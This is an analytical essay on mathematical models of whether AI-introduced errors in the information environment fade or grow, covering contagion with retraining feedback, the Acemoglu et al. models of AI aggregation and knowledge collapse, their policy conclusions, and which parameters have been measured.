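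## Mathematical models of whether errors fade, settle or grow

Errors enter the information environment through AI answers, published pages and retrained models. They leave when someone corrects, deletes or forgets them. A mathematical model can show which conditions make errors fade or grow, even if nobody has measured its parameters well enough to predict when this will happen or how common errors will become.

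### A stock of false statements

Suppose that people and AI systems publish V statements a year, that a share *r* of them are false, and that corrections and deletions remove a share *c* of all false statements in circulation each year. Then:

NEXT YEAR'S STOCK = (1 − *c*) × THIS YEAR'S STOCK + *r* × V

The stock of errors stops changing when it reaches *r*V/*c*, the level at which removals equal additions. With a million statements a year (V), an error rate of 10% (*r*) and an annual removal rate of 20% (*c*), the stock settles at 500,000. If it starts from zero, it gets about halfway there in three years and about 90% of the way in ten.

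If the error rate halves while the volume doubles, the stock stays at 500,000. ChatGPT's user numbers rose by a third between February and September 2026. If the number of answers rose in proportion, the error rate would have had to fall by a quarter to keep the number of wrong answers constant. If *V* grows by a fixed percentage every year while *r* and *c* stay the same, the stock eventually grows at the same rate and never settles.

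The number of false statements can stay the same while their share of all statements falls. Suppose true statements also disappear at 10% a year as pages go offline. In the first case, there are 500,000 false statements and 9 million true ones, so 5.3% are false. After the error rate halves and the volume doubles, there are still 500,000 false statements but 19 million true ones, so the false share falls to 2.6%. A reader who comes across statements at random is less likely to see a false one, but correcting them all would take a fact-checker as much work as before.

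The stock settles because removals rise in proportion to it. If fact-checkers can instead remove only 80,000 statements a year and 100,000 new ones appear, the stock keeps growing by 20,000 a year. Proportional removal is more realistic when one correction reaches many copies, as when a developer fixes a persistent error in a chatbot that millions of people use. It is less realistic when an error is copied across unconnected websites and someone has to find each copy.

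### A constant AI error in a social network

In the stock calculation, a false statement never leads to another. A 2026 model of AI in social networks adds this contagion. It follows the average distortion of people's beliefs, E, and the distortion of the AI's output, *q*. Distortion measures the distance from the truth, so zero means that there is no error. The model has five parameters:

| Symbol | Meaning |
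|---|---|
| μ | The share of people's information that comes from AI |
| δ | Verification, the share of distortion that people shed in each round by checking or forgetting |
| α | Social amplification, the factor by which distortion grows as people pass it to each other |
| κ | Filtering, the share of the AI's error that a filter removes before it reaches people |
| γ | The weight on old data when the developer retrains the AI |

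In each round, people get a share 1 − μ of their information from each other, with its distortion multiplied by α. They get the other share, μ, from the AI after filtering. They then shed a share δ of the total distortion. This gives:

NEW E = *m* × E + *b* × *q*

where *m* = (1 − δ)(1 − μ)α and *b* = (1 − δ)μ(1 − κ)

If the AI's error stays constant and *m* is below 1, E settles when E = *m*E + *bq*, which gives a long-run distortion of *bq*/(1 − *m*). The numerical cases that follow are illustrations calculated from these equations with invented values, not results that the researchers published. With α = 1.1, δ = 0.2, μ = 0.3 and κ = 0, *m* is 0.616 and *b* is 0.24, so the distortion settles at 0.24/0.384, or 0.625 times the AI's error. It reaches 0.24*q* after one round, 0.39*q* after two, and 91% of its long-run value after five.

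If *m* is 1 or more, even a small constant error from the AI makes distortion grow without limit, because people amplify falsehoods at least as fast as they discard them.

### Retraining on what people believe

When the developer retrains the AI on text from the society it has influenced, *q* changes as well:

NEW *q* = γ × *q* + (1 − γ) × E

On the boundary between fading and growing, both distortions can stay constant at a nonzero level. The retraining equation then gives *q* = E, and substituting this into the first equation gives E = (*m* + *b*)E, so the boundary is at *m* + *b* = 1. Distortion dies out if *m* + *b* is below 1 and grows if it is above 1.

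In the first example, *m* + *b* is 0.856, so retraining removes the error completely. With γ = 0.9, distortion eventually shrinks by about 3% a round. People check for errors, which keeps their beliefs less distorted than the AI's output, so the AI improves by learning from them.

The outcome is different with α = 1.3, δ = 0.1, μ = 0.3 and γ = 0.9, which give *m* = 0.819 and *b* = 0.27. A constant AI error would settle at 1.49*q* in society, so people would end up more distorted than the AI. With retraining, the AI learns from these more distorted people. Because *m* + *b* is 1.089, which is above 1, distortion grows by about 2.9% a round and doubles in about 24 rounds.

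The weight on old data, γ, affects the speed of change but not which side of the boundary a society is on. In the second example, growth falls to about 0.5% a round at γ = 0.99 and rises to 6% at γ = 0.5. Slower retraining would give a developer more time to notice the problem but would not solve it.

The retraining equation leaves out any new errors. Once the existing distortion has died out, the AI stays perfect forever, which no real system does. Suppose instead that every round of retraining adds a new error *u*, for example because raters prefer a flattering answer. If the developer trained only on clean text, the AI's error would settle at *u*/(1 − γ). In the first example, the AI also learns from a society that settles at 0.625 times the AI's own error, so:

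*q* = *u*/(1 − γ) + 0.625 × *q*

The solution is 2.67 times the error with clean text. If clean training would leave an AI with a distortion of 3, it settles at 8 and society at 5. In general, the multiplier is (1 − *m*)/(1 − *m* − *b*), and it rises steeply near the boundary. The following values again use δ = 0.2, μ = 0.3 and κ = 0:

| Social amplification α | People's distortion if the AI's error stays at *q* | AI's long-run error with retraining and new errors, compared with clean training |
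|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.55*q* | 2.2 times |
| 1.1 | 0.63*q* | 2.7 times |
| 1.2 | 0.73*q* | 3.7 times |
| 1.3 | 0.88*q* | 8.5 times |
| 1.4 | 1.11*q* | Grows without limit |

Raising α from 1.2 to 1.3 more than doubles the AI's long-run error, even though the developer adds no more errors than before. A society can therefore be stable and still have far more error than the AI's training alone would cause.

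### Whether more AI calls for more filtering

The researchers who built the contagion model conclude that regulators must filter AI output more strictly as AI supplies a larger share of information. They connect this to the EU's AI Act and Digital Services Act. Setting *m* + *b* equal to 1 gives the minimum filter:

REQUIRED κ = 1 − (1 − *m*) / ((1 − δ)μ)

They state that the required κ rises with μ in any society that would be stable without AI, which means that α(1 − δ) is below 1. But such a society never needs a filter in this model. With no filter, *m* + *b* is a weighted average of two numbers:

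*m* + *b* = (1 − μ) × α(1 − δ) + μ × (1 − δ)

The first number, α(1 − δ), is below 1 by assumption, and the second, 1 − δ, is below 1 whenever people do any checking, so their average is below 1 at every AI share. In this case the formula for κ rises with μ but stays negative, which means no filter is needed. In the first example, it gives −0.6 at μ = 0.3 and −0.4 at μ = 0.5.

A filter is needed only in societies that would be unstable without AI, and there the required share falls as AI spreads. With α = 1.3 and δ = 0.1:

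| AI share of information μ | Required filter κ |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | No filter is enough |
| 0.2 | 0.64 |
| 0.3 | 0.33 |
| 0.4 | 0.17 |
| 0.5 | 0.08 |
| 0.63 or more | 0 |

This happens because the model multiplies distortion by α when people hear it from each other but not when they hear it from the AI, so each conversation the AI replaces removes some amplification. At an AI share of 0.1, people amplify errors so much among themselves that even a perfect AI could not stop the growth.

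The policy conclusion that more AI calls for more filtering would follow if retraining itself amplified errors. If the AI picks up φ times the distortion in its training data, the condition for fading becomes *m* + φ*b* < 1, and the first example, with α = 1.1, stays stable only if φ is below 1.6. At φ = 2, the filter it needs rises from 0.2 when μ is 0.3 to 0.3 when μ is 0.5. The published model doesn't include this amplification, but it is plausible, since Glickman and Sharot's network amplified the bias in the human judgments it learned from.

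### How much depends on amplification

In the published model, errors grow only if α is above 1. The researchers justify their equations by describing people who average each other's beliefs, but by their measure of distortion, an average of several beliefs is never more distorted than those beliefs are on average. Averaging alone therefore gives an α of at most 1, and any amount of checking is then enough to make errors die out. Something else would have to raise α above 1, such as people repeating falsehoods more eagerly than corrections. People might do this with sensational rumours, but probably not with an outdated benefit rate, unless they pass it on repeatedly and nobody passes on the correction.

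The equations are also approximations that apply when beliefs are close to the truth. A growth rate of 2.9% means that small errors will grow. They must eventually stop growing, because a belief can't be more than completely wrong, but the growth rate doesn't show at what level.

In this model, the shape of the network affects how long errors last but not whether they eventually die out. If people mostly talk to others like themselves, pockets of error persist longer, so a regulator who wants to limit distortion within a few years may need a stronger filter than the long-run condition requires. If a small core of platforms and accounts has most of the influence, filtering what reaches the core reduces risk more than spreading the same effort evenly.

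### An AI that averages what people believe

*How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studies a similar loop in which errors always settle. Each person starts with a private estimate of some quantity. The estimates contain random errors but are right on average, and no further information arrives. In every round, people average their neighbours' beliefs and an AI's output, and the AI updates towards a weighted average of everyone's beliefs. The AI's update has the same form as the retraining equation above.

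Nobody in this model checks or amplifies anything. In the terms of the contagion model, α is 1 and both δ and κ are 0, so *m* + *b* is exactly 1. Everyone converges on a single belief. The remaining error is the distance between that belief and the plain average of the original estimates, which is the best estimate anyone could make with that information. Acemoglu and colleagues call this distance the learning gap.

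The gap exists because some people's estimates count for too much. Suppose two thirds of the population belong to a majority and one third to a minority, and two people are five times as likely to be connected if they belong to the same group. The majority's estimates should have 67% of the weight in the final belief. Without AI they have 76%, because the majority hears mostly itself and the minority also hears the majority. The next table applies the published formula to an AI whose training data represent both groups in proportion to their size. The reliance figures are the weight that people give to the AI in each round:

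| Reliance on the AI | Majority's final weight, slow updating | Majority's final weight, fast updating |
|---|---|---|
| Both groups 30% | 68% | 71% |
| Majority 10%, minority 90% | 71% | 78% |

A slow AI keeps 90% of its previous output in each round, and a fast one keeps 10%. The slow AI improves on 76% whether the groups rely on it equally or the minority relies on it much more. The fast AI helps in the first case but makes matters worse in the second, because it mostly repeats the majority's current beliefs to people who would otherwise have listened to each other.

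The main theorem generalises this. A developer can't know exactly how segregated a society is or how much each group relies on AI, so Acemoglu and colleagues look for training weights that reduce the gap for every pattern of reliance and a wide range of segregation. Some range of weights does this if the AI updates more slowly than a certain threshold, but none does if it updates faster. The theorem assumes strong segregation. When the majority is twice the size of the minority, the range of segregation must start above 4 times as many connections within groups as between them and extend beyond 40 times as many, though the researchers describe these bounds as sufficient rather than necessary.

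When both groups rely on the AI equally and only lightly, giving the minority extra weight in training helps at moderate levels of segregation. At low levels it overcorrects, and at high levels the groups hear too little from each other to correct the AI. If a majority twice the size of the minority accounts for more than 80% of the training weight, the AI always widens the gap between the groups, and more segregation widens it further.

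The researchers also consider several local aggregators, such as local newspapers or specialised AI systems, each trained on the people who know its topic. These improve learning on every topic, while replacing them with a single global AI worsens learning on at least one. The result supports the worry that a few dominant chatbots could harm collective knowledge, but it partly follows from the assumptions that each local system learns only from the informed group and that this group relies on it more than the other group does. A local newspaper that leads its readers to trust it on subjects it knows nothing about would not meet these conditions.

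The model also leaves out errors that everyone shares. In it, the original estimates are right on average, so pooling them fairly gives a good answer. If everyone began with the same misconception, perfect aggregation would preserve it, and the measured learning gap would be zero.

### Accurate answers and the incentive to learn

AI could harm collective knowledge even if its answers contained no systematic error. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) distinguishes general knowledge, such as how a disease works, from knowledge of a particular case, such as one patient's symptoms. People learn both at once. A programmer who fixes a rare bug benefits mainly from the fix, but if they post an explanation, others gain general knowledge. If an AI fixes the bug instead, the programmer has no reason to study it and doesn't post an explanation.

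General knowledge also goes out of date. In the model, it follows this rule:

1 / NEXT KNOWLEDGE = 1 / (KNOWLEDGE + NEW LEARNING) + DRIFT

Knowledge here means the precision of the public's best estimate, which is the inverse of its variance. Drift is the variance that a changing world adds in each period. Suppose drift is 0.1 and knowledge starts at 5. If nobody learns anything new, knowledge falls to 3.3 after one period, then to 2.5, then to 2. To keep it at 5, the community needs to add 5 units of new learning in every period before drift occurs.

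How much people learn depends on the reward. General knowledge raises the reward, because it makes facts about a particular case more useful, and accurate AI lowers it. The outcome then depends on the elasticity of effort, the percentage by which people cut their learning when the reward falls by 1%. When knowledge is already scarce and halves again, the learning needed to maintain it falls to about a quarter. The learning that people actually do falls by an amount that depends on the elasticity:

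| Elasticity of effort | Learning needed after knowledge halves | Learning that people do |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | A quarter | A half |
| 4 | A quarter | A quarter |
| 6 | A quarter | An eighth |

With an elasticity below 4, people do more than enough to maintain a small stock of knowledge, so knowledge recovers from any level above zero. Accurate AI lowers the level at which the stock settles but cannot eliminate it. With an elasticity above 4, a small stock shrinks to nothing, which the researchers call knowledge collapse. A larger stock survives only if it starts above a tipping point, which rises as AI becomes more accurate. Beyond a certain accuracy, knowledge collapses however large the initial stock. A small improvement in the AI can therefore cause a sudden drop in the long-run level of knowledge.

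Acemoglu and colleagues find that moderately accurate AI can make people better off, while very accurate AI makes them worse off in the long run. MIT's Stone Center, which published the paper, describes the policy they derive in its summary, *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026). The policy starts with a temporary moratorium on AI that gives personal recommendations, which would let knowledge recover above the tipping point, and then permanently caps the AI's accuracy. In the model, better sharing of what people learn, for instance through public forums, always helps and needs no cap.

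Capping an AI's accuracy is a strange remedy for anyone worried about false answers. In the mathematical model, the cap does not damage general knowledge because the AI's errors are random, differ from person to person and concern only private circumstances. But a real system made less accurate on purpose might give millions of people the same wrong answer, and some of them would publish it.

The extreme result also depends on the assumption that personal advice has no value without general knowledge. A patient can benefit from a correct prescription without knowing how the drug works, as long as someone else knows. If AI generates some new knowledge, the stock of general knowledge falls to a low level instead of zero. Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that the people in the model are identical and live for only one period, so generations don't overlap. Older people who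 pass on what they know could preserve knowledge when the young have little reason to acquire it, and Robbins argues that including them would change the results on stability.

*The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (Kallel, 2026) concludes that catastrophe is not guaranteed, and favours better pooling of validated human knowledge. It cites a 25% decline in public knowledge sharing on Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions. Acemoglu and colleagues also cite evidence of falling activity there and on Wikipedia, in areas where ChatGPT is a good substitute. Stone Center calls this evidence "suggestive". That seems right, because the evidence shows that people ask and answer less in public, but programmers who get help from a chatbot may still learn from it, and a drop in repetitive questions removes little general knowledge.

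### When better AI means less checking

The knowledge-collapse model has no false beliefs that spread, but the same incentive could weaken verification in the contagion model. Suppose developers halve the AI's constant error in the first example, and people respond by checking less:

| AI's error | Verification δ | People's long-run distortion |
|---|---|---|
| *q* | 0.2 | 0.63*q* |
| Half of *q* | 0.2 | 0.31*q* |
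| Half of *q* | 0.1 | 0.44*q* |
| Half of *q* | 0 | 0.65*q* |

The benefit would disappear only if people stopped checking altogether. With retraining, less checking is more dangerous, because *m* + *b* rises above 1 once δ falls below about 0.065. Distortion then grows no matter how small the AI's initial error was.

The models differ on when people make less effort. In the contagion model, people check less when AI output is more common or more distorted, because checking becomes harder. In the knowledge-collapse model, people learn less when the AI is more accurate. Both could be true, since checking an answer and learning a subject are different activities. If the first effect is stronger, more accurate AI both reduces errors and leads people to check more, but if the second is stronger, reduced learning offsets part of the gain in accuracy. An experiment could test which is stronger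 by giving people AI systems of different accuracy for several months and recording how often they consult other sources.

### Which parameters anyone has measured

Researchers have measured quantities that resemble some of these parameters, but none that could go straight into the equations:

| Parameter | Closest measurement | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate *r* | Audits of news and election answers | A rate for the questions that people ordinarily ask |
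| Removal rate *c* | Publishers had not acted on over 98% of papers with invented references | Rates for web pages |
| AI share μ | 57% of people in nine countries saw AI search answers in a week | The share of all their information |
| Verification δ | 36% to 42% of an AI's effect on political opinions remained after a month | The fading of factual errors, and how much of it comes from checking |
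| Amplification α | Debunking a conspiracy theory affected people's mock posts more than promoting one | How often people repeat everyday errors |
| Filtering κ | arXiv's moderators stopped about a fifth of invented references | The effect of filters inside chatbots |
| Weight on old data γ | None, because developers rarely publish their training data | The share of new text in each model's training, and how much of it AI influenced |
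| Elasticity of effort | Falling activity on Stack Overflow | The change in learning for a given change in its reward |

The length of a round matters too. If about 60% of a belief fades in a month, as in the experiment on political opinions, δ is 0.6 for monthly rounds but about 0.19 for weekly ones. A growth rate of 2.9% a round would be alarming if a round lasted a week but much less so if it lasted a year. All the parameters have to refer to the same period, which is awkward because people talk every day while developers retrain models every few months.

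Researchers could test the contagion model without measuring each parameter. They could track false claims that chatbots have repeated, checking for several years how often each one appears in new models' answers and how many people believe it in surveys. If both measures fell across many claims, *m* + *b* would probably be below 1. Researchers would need to compare these claims with similar ones that chatbots never repeated, since public interest in most rumours fades anyway.

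### Forecasts

These papers make conditional predictions and don't forecast an error rate for a particular year, so no audit can confirm or refute them directly. For example, Acemoglu and colleagues expect collective knowledge to be more resilient where institutions require a minimum of learning, as medical schools do, than where learning is voluntary. Comparing the two settings over several years would be a fair test. The decline on Stack Overflow can't serve as a test because it happened before they published the model and helped to motivate it.

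Forecasts of model collapse are the closest to being confirmed or refuted. The strongest forecast, that new models will get worse overall as AI text spreads across the web, has not come true so far. The weaker forecast, that models will lose rare facts, is still unresolved. Testing it would require asking successive models the same questions about obscure subjects.
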